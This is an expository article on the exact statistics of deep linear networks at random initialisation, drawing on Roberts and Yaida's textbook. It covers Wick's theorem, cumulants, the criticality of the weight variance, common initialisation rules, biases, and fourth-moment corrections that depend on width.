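# Deep linear networks at random initialisation: exact statistics and the roles of weight variance, depth and width

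## Deep linear networks and averages of Gaussian weights

A neural network computes a function using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the sum. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error on example data. In a deep linear network, the activation function is the identity, so each neuron outputs its weighted sum, and the whole network multiplies the input by a series of matrices.

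Before training, a network's weights are random, so its output for any given input is random too. How the output varies between draws of the weights depends on the size of the weights, the number of neurons in each layer and the number of layers. For a deep linear network, one can calculate this dependence exactly. Roberts and Yaida (2021) set out the calculation in the third chapter of *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a textbook based on research with Boris Hanin, using little beyond matrix multiplication and one theorem about Gaussian variables.

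### The model and its random weights

Let the input $x$ have $n_0$ components and let layer $\ell$ have $n_\ell$ neurons. Write $z_i^{(\ell)}$ for the preactivation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, meaning its value before the activation function acts. In a linear network this is also the neuron's output. The layers follow from one another by

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)}=\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}z_j^{(\ell)},\qquad z^{(0)}=x .$$

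Most networks also add a constant to each sum, the bias. Roberts and Yaida set the biases to zero here, which leaves a pure product of matrices:

$$z^{(L)}=W^{(L)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}x .$$

The input is layer 0, the first preactivations are layer 1, and the output is layer $L$. The depth $L$ therefore counts weight matrices, and a network of depth $L$ has $L-1$ hidden layers. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) labels the first preactivations 0 instead, so the exponents in its formulas differ by one from the book's.

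Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $C_W/n_{\ell-1}$, where $n_{\ell-1}$ is the width of the layer that feeds it. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}^{(\ell)}\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W_{i_1j_1}^{(\ell)}W_{i_2j_2}^{(\ell)}\big]=\delta_{i_1i_2}\,\delta_{j_1j_2}\,\frac{C_W}{n_{\ell-1}} .$$

The Kronecker delta $\delta_{ab}$ equals 1 when its two indices agree and 0 otherwise, so by the second formula, different weights have zero covariance. The weight variance $C_W$ is the same in every layer. We divide it by the width because a neuron adds up $n_{\ell-1}$ terms of random sign, and the variances of those terms add. Without the division, wider layers would produce larger values. With $C_W=1$ and a width of 100, a typical weight is about 0.1 in size.

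Drawing the initial weights independently at random lets the neurons in a hidden layer compute different things. Roberts and Yaida point out that if every weight started at zero, all the neurons in the layer would do the same computation, and the layer would behave as though it had one neuron. The Gaussian is a convenient choice of distribution, but some practitioners prefer a uniform distribution or a Gaussian with its tails cut off. For wide networks, distributions with the same mean and variance give results that differ only by order one over the width. The exact formulas at finite width, however, hold only for Gaussian weights.

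### Linear in the input, not in the weights

A deep linear network can only compute a linear map, however many layers it has, because a product of matrices is a matrix. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) states that this makes it of limited use for general machine learning. Deep linear networks are interesting because their output depends nonlinearly on the weights. Doubling every weight in a network with $L$ layers multiplies the output by $2^L$, whereas doubling the input only doubles it.

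The smallest example is a network with two layers of one neuron each, which outputs $w_2w_1x$. If the target is $x$, the squared error is proportional to $(w_2w_1-1)^2$. For a one-layer model with a single weight $w$, it is proportional to $(w-1)^2$, a parabola with one minimum. The two-layer model instead has a curve of perfect solutions, $w_2w_1=1$, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The point $w_1=w_2=0$ between the branches is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the error is not, and the error falls in some directions and rises in others. So although the two models can represent exactly the same functions, training them by gradient descent is a different problem.

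*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several behaviours of practical deep networks that remain when the nonlinear activation function is removed. Saddles dominate the error surface. Training goes through sharp transitions, with some parts of the task learned much faster than others. Gradient descent can oscillate at the edge of stability, and the solution it reaches can depend strongly on the starting weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) makes much the same case for deep linear networks as a model, adding that they have more parameters than they need, as practical networks do, yet can still be analysed. Their training is still not easy to follow, partly because matrix multiplication depends on the order of the factors, according to *Compressive Sensing*. As a fully connected linear network learns,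 the directions along which its overall matrix stretches the input generally turn, and the amounts of stretching also change.

The same complication affects the statistics at the start of training. Each weight is Gaussian, but the output is a sum of products of $L$ weights, and products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian. Roberts and Yaida compare the deep linear network's place in deep learning to that of the harmonic oscillator in quantum mechanics, the solvable example on which students learn the methods. The comparison seems fair for questions about how random signals pass through many layers, and Bahri and colleagues use the linear case to introduce finite-width effects that nonlinear networks share. The linear network does not help explain which functions a deep network can represent, because it lacks nonlinear activations.

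### Depth can shrink the set of maps

Adding layers to a linear network can make it less expressive. Roberts and Yaida's example is a two-layer network whose hidden layer has a single neuron. If the input and output each have ten components, the first matrix reduces the ten input numbers to one, and the second multiplies that number by a fixed list of ten. The output therefore lies on the same line through the origin for every input.

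A general ten-by-ten matrix has 100 free entries. The network with the one-neuron bottleneck has 20 weights, and one of these is redundant, because doubling the first matrix and halving the second leaves their product unchanged. The matrices this network can represent therefore form a set of dimension 19 rather than 100.

In general, a linear network can represent exactly the matrices of rank at most $r$, where $r$ is the smallest width in the network, including the input and output (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019, *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. When $r$ is smaller than both the input width $n_0$ and the output width $n_L$, the set of these matrices has dimension $r(n_0+n_L-r)$, which is $1\times(10+10-1)=19$ in the example.

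Their result also sharpens a remark in the textbook, where Roberts and Yaida write that deep linear networks "generically represent a smaller set of functions" than a one-layer network with the same input and output. This holds only if some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. If every hidden layer in the example has ten neurons or more, the network can represent every ten-by-ten matrix, because one layer can apply the matrix while the others pass the values along unchanged.

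A bottleneck makes the set of matrices that the network can represent smaller and non-convex. The unrestricted set is convex because the average of any two matrices of the same size is another matrix of that size. A one-neuron bottleneck allows only matrices of rank at most one, and the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, so the restricted set is not convex. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) describes such restricted sets by the polynomial equations that the matrix entries must satisfy.

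Depth therefore doesn't change which maps a network without a bottleneck can compute, but it does change how likely random weights are to produce each map. For example, if every layer has ten neurons, a one-layer network and a five-layer network can compute the same functions, but random weights produce those functions with different probabilities. Describing this difference requires some vocabulary for random variables.

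### Moments and Wick's theorem

For a fixed input, each random draw of all the weights gives a set of preactivations, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over infinitely many such draws. A moment is the average of a product of preactivations, such as $\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]$ or $\mathbb{E}[z_1^4]$, and its order is the number of factors. Physicists, including Roberts and Yaida, prefer the word correlator.

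Every odd moment, including the mean, is zero. A weight matrix and its negative are equally likely, and negating the last matrix negates every preactivation in that layer, so the contributions to an odd moment cancel in pairs. The second moment measures the typical size of the signal. The fourth and higher even moments depend increasingly on rare draws with very large values.

For the weights themselves, a single theorem supplies all the moments. Physicists call it Wick's theorem, after the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick, who used a version of it in quantum field theory in 1950. Statisticians had it much earlier. Isserlis, in *On a Formula for the Product-Moment Coefficient of Any Order*, extended a known formula for four Gaussian variables to any number of them in 1918. Let $z_1,\dots,z_{2m}$ be jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariances $K_{ab}=\mathbb{E}[z_az_b]$. The theorem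 states that

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2\cdots z_{2m}]=\sum_{\text{all pairings}}K_{a_1b_1}K_{a_2b_2}\cdots K_{a_mb_m} .$$

To use it, one splits the $2m$ variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and sums these products over all possible pairings. Replacing a pair by its covariance is called a Wick contraction.

Four variables allow three pairings, since the first variable can have any of the other three as its partner and the remaining two must then go together:

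$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]=K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23} .$$

The formula also holds when some of the variables are the same. If all four are the same variable with variance $K$, each of the three pairings contributes $K^2$, so the fourth moment is $3K^2$. If two are $z_1$ and two are $z_2$, the formula gives $\mathbb{E}[z_1^2z_2^2]=K_{11}K_{22}+2K_{12}^2$, which reduces to the product of the two variances when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated.

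The general count goes the same way. The first of $2m$ variables has $2m-1$ possible partners, the next unpaired one has $2m-3$, and so on down to 1. The number of pairings is the product of these odd numbers,

$$(2m-1)!!=(2m-1)(2m-3)\cdots 3\cdot 1=\frac{(2m)!}{2^m\,m!},$$

which gives 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945 for moments of order 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A single Gaussian variable of variance $K$ therefore has $\mathbb{E}[z^{2m}]=(2m-1)!!\,K^m$.

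The proof that Roberts and Yaida give rests on one integral. For a Gaussian vector with mean zero and any fixed numbers $J_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_a J_az_a\Big)\Big]=\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{a,b}J_aK_{ab}J_b\Big),$$

as one finds by completing the square in the exponent. Now differentiate both sides once with respect to each of $J_1,\dots,J_{2m}$ and then set every $J$ to zero. On the left, each derivative brings down one factor of $z$, which produces the moment. On the right, only the term of the exponential series with exactly $2m$ factors of $J$ survives, and it carries the prefactor $1/(2^m\,m!)$. There are $(2m)!$ ways to match the derivatives to the factors. They fall into groups of $2^m\,m!$ that yield the same pairing, because one can swap the two members of any pair and list the pairs in any order. The group size cancels the prefactor, and each pairing appears with coefficient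 one. For four variables this means 24 matchings in three groups of eight.

The theorem is even simpler for the weights of a network. Two different weights have zero covariance, so a pairing contributes only when each pair consists of the same weight twice. This eliminates many terms from the long sums over neuron indices.

### Cumulants, and a product that is not Gaussian

Wick's theorem says that a Gaussian distribution with mean zero holds no information beyond its covariances. Any departure from the theorem's prediction is accordingly a sign that a distribution is not Gaussian, and cumulants measure such departures. A cumulant (physicists say connected correlator) is what remains of a moment after one removes the part that lower moments explain. For variables with vanishing odd moments, the fourth cumulant is

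$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_3z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_3]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_4]-\mathbb{E}[z_1z_4]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_3] .$$

For Gaussian variables the three subtracted terms are exactly the three pairings, and the result is zero.

The general definition works upwards from low orders. Take all the ways of splitting $M$ variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each splitting, and add up the products; the total must equal the $M$-th moment. One of the splittings puts all the variables into a single group, and its term is the new cumulant. For one variable whose odd moments vanish, the rule gives a fourth cumulant of $\mathbb{E}[z^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2$ and a sixth of

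$$\mathbb{E}[z^6]-15\,\mathbb{E}[z^4]\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]+30\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^3 .$$

A Gaussian of variance 1 has moments 1, 3 and 15, and both expressions vanish. So does every higher cumulant.

The product $p=uv$ of two independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, is the output of a deep linear network with two layers of one neuron each, $C_W=1$ and input 1. Because $u$ and $v$ are independent, each moment of $p$ is the product of the corresponding moments of $u$ and $v$. The variance of $p$ is $1\times1=1$, the same as that of each factor, but its fourth moment is $3\times3=9$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of variance 1, so its fourth cumulant is 6. Its sixth moment is $15\times15=225$, compared with 15 for the Gaussian, and its sixth cumulant is 120.

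The product exceeds 3 in absolute value in about 2 per cent of draws, while a Gaussian of the same variance does so in about 0.3 per cent. The product also falls within 0.1 of zero more often, in about 22 per cent of draws compared with about 8 per cent for the Gaussian. A large product needs two fairly large factors, which occur together more often than a single Gaussian draw falls as far from zero. One small factor is enough to make the product small.

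We can also get the 9 by averaging over $v$ first, with $u$ fixed. For each fixed $u$, $p$ is Gaussian with variance $u^2$, so the product is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. The fourth moment at fixed $u$ is $3u^4$, and averaging this over $u$ gives $3\times3=9$.

### Averaging over the newest weights first

The same two-stage average works for a network of any size. The preactivations in layer $\ell$ depend on the matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(\ell)}$ and on nothing later. The weights in $W^{(\ell+1)}$ are therefore independent of them, and one can average over these new weights first, treating the previous layer as a list of fixed numbers. For the second moment this gives

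$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_{i_1}^{(\ell+1)}z_{i_2}^{(\ell+1)}\big]=\sum_{j_1,j_2=1}^{n_\ell}\mathbb{E}\big[W_{i_1j_1}^{(\ell+1)}W_{i_2j_2}^{(\ell+1)}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_{j_1}^{(\ell)}z_{j_2}^{(\ell)}\big]=\delta_{i_1i_2}\,\frac{C_W}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j^{(\ell)})^2\big] .$$

The first equality inserts the layer equation and uses independence to split the average in two. The second contracts the pair of new weights, which forces $i_1=i_2$ and $j_1=j_2$. The right-hand side then contains a second moment of the previous layer and a factor of $C_W$ from the new weights. Repeating the step gives one such factor per layer, and these factors determine whether the signal grows or decays with depth.

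Higher moments need more pairings but no new idea. A moment of order $2m$ in layer $\ell+1$ involves $2m$ new weights and hence $(2m-1)!!$ pairings. For a single input, every pairing that survives leaves the same average of the previous layer,

$$\Big(\frac{C_W}{n_\ell}\Big)^{m}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}(z_j^{(\ell)})^2\Big)^{m}\Big] .$$

The new layer's distribution thus depends only on the old layer's squared length. Given that length, the new preactivations are independent Gaussians, each with variance $C_W/n_\ell$ times the squared length. The length varies from draw to draw, and mixing over its values makes the deeper layers non-Gaussian.

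The first layer's preactivations, unlike those of later layers, are exactly Gaussian at any width because the input is fixed.

Multiplying out the whole chain of matrices, instead of working step by step, quickly becomes impractical. In a network of depth 5 with 100 neurons in every layer and 100 input components, each output is a sum over $100^5$, or ten billion, paths from input to output, and each path contributes a product of five weights. The second moment would involve every pair of paths, or $10^{20}$ terms. Averaging layer by layer replaces that sum with five applications of one rule.

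The method requires each new layer's weights to be independent of everything before them. A network that used the same random matrix in every layer would not satisfy this condition, because the previous layer's output would already depend on the matrix that multiplies it. Trained networks generally do not satisfy it either, because gradient descent updates each matrix using all the others, so the weights in different layers are no longer independent after the first step.

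## How weight variance sets the size of the signal

Averaging layer by layer gives the size of the signal at any depth. The calculation is no harder for two inputs than for one, and using two is more informative because a network can learn to treat inputs differently only if their signals stay distinguishable.

### The recursion for two inputs

Send two inputs $x$ and $x'$ through the same network, so that both meet the same weights, and write $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for their preactivations. In the first layer,

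$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{(1)}z_k'^{(1)}\big]=\sum_{j,m=1}^{n_0}\mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}^{(1)}W_{km}^{(1)}\big]\,x_jx'_m=\delta_{ik}\,C_W\,\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}x_jx'_j .$$

Only terms with $i=k$ and $j=m$ survive, as before. The remaining sum, divided by $n_0$, is the input overlap $G^{(0)}(x,x')$. It is zero for perpendicular inputs and equals the mean square of the input's components when $x'=x$.

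For later layers, averaging over the newest weights first works as it did for a single input:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{(\ell+1)}z_k'^{(\ell+1)}\big]&=\sum_{j,m=1}^{n_\ell}\mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}W_{km}^{(\ell+1)}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{(\ell)}z_m'^{(\ell)}\big]\\&=\delta_{ik}\,C_W\,\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{(\ell)}z_j'^{(\ell)}\big].\end{aligned}$$

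Let $G^{(\ell)}(x,x')$ stand for $\mathbb{E}[z_j^{(\ell)}z_j'^{(\ell)}]$, which is the same for every neuron $j$ in the layer. The sum over $j$ then gives $n_\ell$ equal terms, the width cancels, and Roberts and Yaida arrive at

$$G^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_W\,G^{(\ell)}(x,x'),\qquad G^{(\ell)}(x,x')=C_W^{\,\ell}\,G^{(0)}(x,x').$$

For a single input, $G_2^{(\ell)}$ denotes $G^{(\ell)}(x,x)$, the mean square of one neuron's value. The derivation uses only the mean, variance and independence of the weights, so the resulting formula, unlike those for higher moments, is exact at any width for uniform weights as well as Gaussian ones.

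The cancellation shows why the weight variance should be divided by the width. Weights of variance $v$ multiply the mean square by $n_\ell v$ at each layer, which is a factor of 100 for $v=1$ and 100 neurons. Choosing $v=C_W/n_\ell^2$ makes the factor $C_W/n_\ell$, so the signal vanishes as the layers get wider. Only a variance proportional to $1/n_\ell$ makes the factor independent of the width, even when the widths differ from layer to layer.

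The division can also be applied to each layer's sums instead of its weights. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, multiply each layer's sums by $N^{-a}$ and give the weights variance $N^{-b}$, where $N$ is the width. The signal in hidden layers fed by other hidden layers then keeps a stable size as $N$ grows if $2a+b=1$. This condition holds for weights of variance $1/N$ with unscaled sums ($a=0$, $b=1$) and for weights of variance 1 with sums divided by $\sqrt N$ ($a=1/2$, $b=0$).

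### Why $C_W=1$ is critical for the mean square

A small departure from $C_W=1$ compounds with depth. Over 50 layers, $C_W=0.9$ multiplies the mean square of the signal by $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$, and $C_W=1.1$ multiplies it by $1.1^{50}\approx117$. The signal's root-mean-square size therefore shrinks to about 7 per cent of its original value in the first case and grows about elevenfold in the second.

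Roberts and Yaida call $C_W=1$ critical, a term from the physics of magnets, where a critical temperature separates two kinds of behaviour. The mean square of the output is exactly $C_W^L$ times that of the input, while a network's targets are usually numbers of order one. Roberts and Yaida argue that an output that starts exponentially larger than its target should be very hard to train because of numerical instability, and one that starts exponentially smaller because of lost information. At $C_W=1$ neither problem arises, and the overlap of every pair of inputs passes through all the layers unchanged. They conclude that this value "appears to be essential", but describe the analysis as heuristic.

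The exponential dependence on depth is certain, but it describes an average over networks. In a typical network, the signal stays level at a slightly different weight variance. Deeper networks need $C_W$ tuned more precisely. To keep the mean square within a factor of two of its starting value, a 50-layer network needs $C_W$ between about 0.986 and 1.014, while a five-layer network needs it between about 0.87 and 1.15.

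When $C_W<1$, the outputs shrink with depth, but in exact arithmetic two inputs $x$ and $x'$ remain as distinguishable as before, relative to the size of the signal. The mean squared difference between their outputs is $G^{(L)}(x,x)+G^{(L)}(x',x')-2G^{(L)}(x,x')$. All three terms contain the factor $C_W^L$, so the mean squared difference shrinks at the same rate as the mean squared outputs. Losing information about the inputs therefore requires something else, such as rounding or a bias.

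### Older rules for the starting weights

Practitioners had reached the same condition earlier by requiring each layer to preserve the variance of its signal. LeCun initialisation, a rule from the 1990s, sets each weight's variance to one over the number of incoming connections, so $C_W=1$.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, assumed that a network behaves linearly at the start of training and derived the same product of layer factors. They also analysed the gradient, which passes backwards through the same matrices. Each gradient component is a sum over the neurons a layer feeds into, so preserving the gradient's variance requires a weight variance of $1/n_{\text{out}}$, whereas preserving the forward signal's variance requires $1/n_{\text{in}}$. They compromised on $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$. This gives $C_W=1$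 when the widths are equal, $C_W=0.5$ when a layer widens from 100 neurons to 300, and $C_W=1.5$ when it narrows from 300 to 100.

The conflict between the forward and backward directions is mild. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that if the weights preserve the forward signal exactly, the backward factor at each layer is a ratio of neighbouring widths. In the product over all layers, the intermediate widths cancel and only the widths at the two ends remain, so the mismatch does not build up with depth.

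He et al. derived their rule for the ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This halves the mean square of a distribution symmetric about zero, so $C_W=2$ is needed to compensate. If the activation instead multiplies negative values by a slope $a$, the condition becomes $\tfrac12(1+a^2)C_W=1$, which gives $C_W=1$ when $a=1$, as in the linear network.

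| Rule | Variance of each weight | $C_W$ at equal widths | Factor on the mean square over 50 linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between $\pm1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ | $1/(3n_{\text{in}})$ | 1/3 | about $10^{-24}$ |
| LeCun | $1/n_{\text{in}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Glorot and Bengio | $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ | 1 | 1 |
| He and colleagues | $2/n_{\text{in}}$ | 2 | about $10^{15}$ |

The uniform rule in the top row was the common heuristic that Glorot and Bengio set out to replace. It is still the documented default for linear layers in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

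Kaiming He and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on images with $C_W=2$ and with $C_W=1$, which halves the mean square of the signal at each layer. At 30 layers, the network with $C_W=1$ had vanishing gradients and did not learn at all. At 22 layers both versions learned, though the one with $C_W=2$ began to improve sooner. On a 14-layer model the final error rates were almost the same, at 33.8 and 33.9 per cent. Counting the halvings gives a rough estimate that the signal was 2,000 times too small in the 22-layer network and 33,000 times too small in the 30-layer network. These were nonlinear convolutional networks, so the depths at which training failed do not carry over to linear ones. The results support the premise that exponential decay eventually stops training, but a network can evidently start far from the critical value and still learn.

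### Variance changes the scale and nothing else

The mean square is only one moment, and Roberts and Yaida raise the possibility that higher moments might need a different $C_W$. In a linear network without biases, an identity settles the matter. Write every weight as $W=\sqrt{C_W}\,\hat W$, where $\hat W$ belongs to a reference network with $C_W=1$. Each layer then contributes one factor of $\sqrt{C_W}$, and

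$$z^{(\ell)}=C_W^{\,\ell/2}\,\hat z^{(\ell)} .$$

This holds for every draw of the weights, not just on average. A moment of order $M$ in layer $\ell$ is $C_W^{M\ell/2}$ times its reference value, and any ratio in which the scale cancels, such as $\mathbb{E}[z^4]/\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2$, does not depend on $C_W$. For the network with two layers of one neuron each, raising $C_W$ from 1 to 2 raises the variance from 1 to 4 and the fourth moment from 9 to 144, but the ratio stays at $144/4^2 = 9$.

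The weight variance therefore sets the scale of the distribution, while the shape depends only on depth and width. So if the shape changes with depth, no choice of $C_W$ can keep every moment constant from layer to layer.

Because $C_W$ only rescales the output at initialisation, multiplying the output by $C_W^{-L/2}$ recovers the reference network exactly, for every draw of the weights. This works for any value of $C_W$, so fine-tuning it is unnecessary if only the function at initialisation matters.

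Rescaling the final output can fail on a computer, because it stores numbers within a limited range. With $C_W=0.5$, 50 layers and inputs of size one, the root mean square of the output is $2^{-25}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit half-precision format is $2^{-24}$, so many of the last layer's values become zero, and multiplying by $2^{25}$ cannot recover them. With $C_W=2$, the values reach about $3\times10^7$, but the format's largest number is 65,504. Correcting the scale within each layer avoids both problems, but is equivalent to choosing $C_W=1$.

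He and colleagues had a related problem with image data ranging from −128 to 128. Their rule preserved this large scale through to the output, where the step that turns outputs into probabilities could overflow. One remedy they give is to multiply the weights in each of $L$ layers by $(1/128)^{1/L}$, which spreads the correction evenly across the layers.

The choice of $C_W$ also affects gradient descent. Suppose the multiplier $C_W^{-L/2}$ is part of the network during training. The weights are then $\sqrt{C_W}$ times as large as in the reference network, and the gradient with respect to each weight is $1/\sqrt{C_W}$ times as large. At the same learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each step), the relative change in the weights per step is therefore $1/C_W$ times as large. With $C_W=1/4$, for example, the weights are half as large, the gradients are twice as large, and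 the relative change is four times as large. The two networks train identically only if this network's learning rate is $C_W$ times that of the reference network.

Innocenti and colleagues review the corresponding condition for width. If the learning rate is proportional to $N^{-c}$, stable training of the hidden layers requires $2a+c=1$ as well as $2a+b=1$, so the learning rate must scale with width in the same way as the weight variance. Software usually sets $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0$. Signals then start at a stable size at any width, but the predictions diverge with width once training begins.

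Without the output multiplier, the mismatch grows with depth. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is then $C_W^{(L-1)/2}$ times its reference value, a factor of about $4\times10^{-8}$ for $C_W=0.5$ and 50 layers. A small starting scale lengthens training.

### Adding biases

Now give each neuron a bias, an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $C_b$. There is no division by width, because each neuron has only one bias. Both inputs meet the same bias, so it adds the same amount to every overlap:

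$$G^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,G^{(\ell)}(x,x').$$

At $C_W=1$ the solution is $G^{(\ell)}=G^{(0)}+\ell\,C_b$, which grows linearly with depth. Otherwise it is

$$G^{(\ell)}(x,x')=C_W^{\,\ell}\,G^{(0)}(x,x')+C_b\,\frac{1-C_W^{\,\ell}}{1-C_W} .$$

For $C_W<1$ the first term decays to zero and every overlap approaches the fixed point $C_b/(1-C_W)$, whatever the inputs were. The overlap between two different inputs then equals the mean square of each, so the network must give both the same output.

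The table shows two perpendicular inputs, each with mean square 1, after 50 layers with $C_b=0.1$. Without biases, their overlap would be zero at every depth.

| $C_W$ | Mean square of each signal | Overlap of the two | Overlap divided by mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 1.1 | 234 | 116 | 0.50 |

In the network with $C_W=0.9$, the mean square is exactly 1 in every layer because the biases replace what the weights remove. The outputs nevertheless hardly depend on the input, which checking only the size of the signal would not reveal. The biases cancel in the difference between the two signals, so the mean square of that difference has shrunk by a factor of $0.9^{50}$. Rescaling the output cannot fix this because it scales the bias contribution by the same factor as the rest. The scaling identity no longer holds either, because changing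 $C_W$ now changes the balance between the input and the biases.

The effect is most severe with PyTorch's default initialisation, which draws the biases from the same uniform distribution as the weights, so $C_W=1/3$, $C_b=1/(3n)$ and the fixed point is $1/(2n)$. A linear network with 50 layers of width 100 would have outputs of about 0.07 for any ordinary input. For inputs of size one, the outputs would differ by only around $10^{-12}$, so single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, could not distinguish them.

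At $C_W=1$ the biases do less harm. The mean square of the difference between two signals stays constant, but the biases add a common part that grows with depth and gradually becomes much larger than the difference. Roberts and Yaida call this case semi-critical, since nothing changes exponentially, and reserve the term critical for $C_W=1$ with $C_b=0$. Similarly, Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks*, find that the mean square in a very wide ReLU network with critical weights and a bias variance of 0.1 has no fixed point and grows without limit.

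Murray and colleagues nevertheless argue against setting the bias variance to zero in general, because with many other activation functions the signal then fades towards zero with depth. In their experiments, networks with a small but nonzero bias variance seemed to train best. Those experiments used activation functions that are linear near zero and level off further out, which keeps the signal bounded. A linear network has no such bound, and at $C_W=1$ any nonzero bias variance increases the mean square of the signal at every layer, so the mean square stays constant only when the bias variance is zero.

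## The fourth moment and the dependence between neurons

In a linear network without biases, the weight variance sets the scale of the preactivations, and depth and width set the shape of their distribution. The fourth moment is the lowest moment that depends on this shape. Roberts and Yaida calculate it for a single input in the same way as the second moment, by averaging over the last layer's weights first.

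The example throughout is layer 10 of a network with 100 neurons in every hidden layer. The network has $C_W=1$ and an input of mean square 1, so the mean square $G_2$ equals 1 in every layer.

### Three pairings and a recursion

The product of the preactivations of four neurons $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in layer 1 contains four weights, and Wick's theorem turns their average into a sum over three pairings. Pairing the first weight with the second and the third with the fourth gives

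$$\frac{C_W^2}{n_0^2}\,\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n_0}x_j^2x_k^2=\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}\,\big(G_2^{(1)}\big)^2 .$$

The other two pairings give the same number with the neuron indices matched differently, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_a^{(1)}z_b^{(1)}z_c^{(1)}z_d^{(1)}\big]=\big(\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}+\delta_{ac}\delta_{bd}+\delta_{ad}\delta_{bc}\big)\big(G_2^{(1)}\big)^2 .$$

This is the fourth moment of independent Gaussian variables with variance $G_2^{(1)}$, as expected, because layer 1 is exactly Gaussian at any width.

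In a deeper layer, the random preactivations of the previous layer take the place of the fixed inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_a^{(\ell+1)}z_b^{(\ell+1)}z_c^{(\ell+1)}z_d^{(\ell+1)}\big]=\big(\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}+\delta_{ac}\delta_{bd}+\delta_{ad}\delta_{bc}\big)\,\frac{C_W^2}{n_\ell^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n_\ell}\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j^{(\ell)})^2(z_k^{(\ell)})^2\big] .$$

The neuron indices enter only through the bracket, which is the same in every layer. Let $G_4^{(\ell)}$ be its coefficient in layer $\ell$. The bracket equals 3 when all four indices are the same, 1 when two different indices each appear twice, and 0 otherwise. So $\mathbb{E}[z_j^4]=3G_4$, and $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2z_k^2]=G_4$ when $j\neq k$.

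The remaining sum over the previous layer has the same index pattern, with $j$ in the first two places and $k$ in the last two:

$$\frac{1}{n_\ell^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n_\ell}\big(\delta_{jj}\delta_{kk}+\delta_{jk}\delta_{jk}+\delta_{jk}\delta_{kj}\big)=1+\frac{1}{n_\ell}+\frac{1}{n_\ell} .$$

The first term equals 1 for all $n_\ell^2$ choices of $j$ and $k$. The second and third equal 1 only when $j=k$, which happens in $n_\ell$ of the $n_\ell^2$ cases, so each contributes $1/n_\ell$ and together they give the correction $2/n_\ell$. With 100 neurons, the 9,900 ordered pairs of different neurons each contribute $G_4$, and the 100 pairs of a neuron with itself each contribute $3G_4$. The total is $10{,}200\,G_4$, and dividing by the 10,000 pairs gives $1.02\,G_4$.

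The recursion and its solution are

$$G_4^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\Big(1+\frac{2}{n_\ell}\Big)G_4^{(\ell)},\qquad G_4^{(\ell)}=\big(G_2^{(\ell)}\big)^2\prod_{\ell'=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1+\frac{2}{n_{\ell'}}\Big) .$$

When every hidden layer has width $n$, the product becomes $(1+2/n)^{\ell-1}$. In the example it is $1.02^9\approx1.195$.

The product runs over the hidden layers before layer $\ell$, and their order doesn't affect it. It leaves out the width of layer $\ell$ itself. It also leaves out the input width, because the components of the input are fixed numbers. Narrow layers contribute the largest factors. One layer of 10 neurons contributes a factor of 1.2, about as much as nine layers of 100 neurons together.

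Non-Gaussian behaviour begins in layer 2, where a neuron's fourth moment is $3(1+2/n_1)$ times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian. This ratio is 3.06 with 100 neurons in layer 1 and 9 with a single neuron, as for the product of two independent Gaussian variables.

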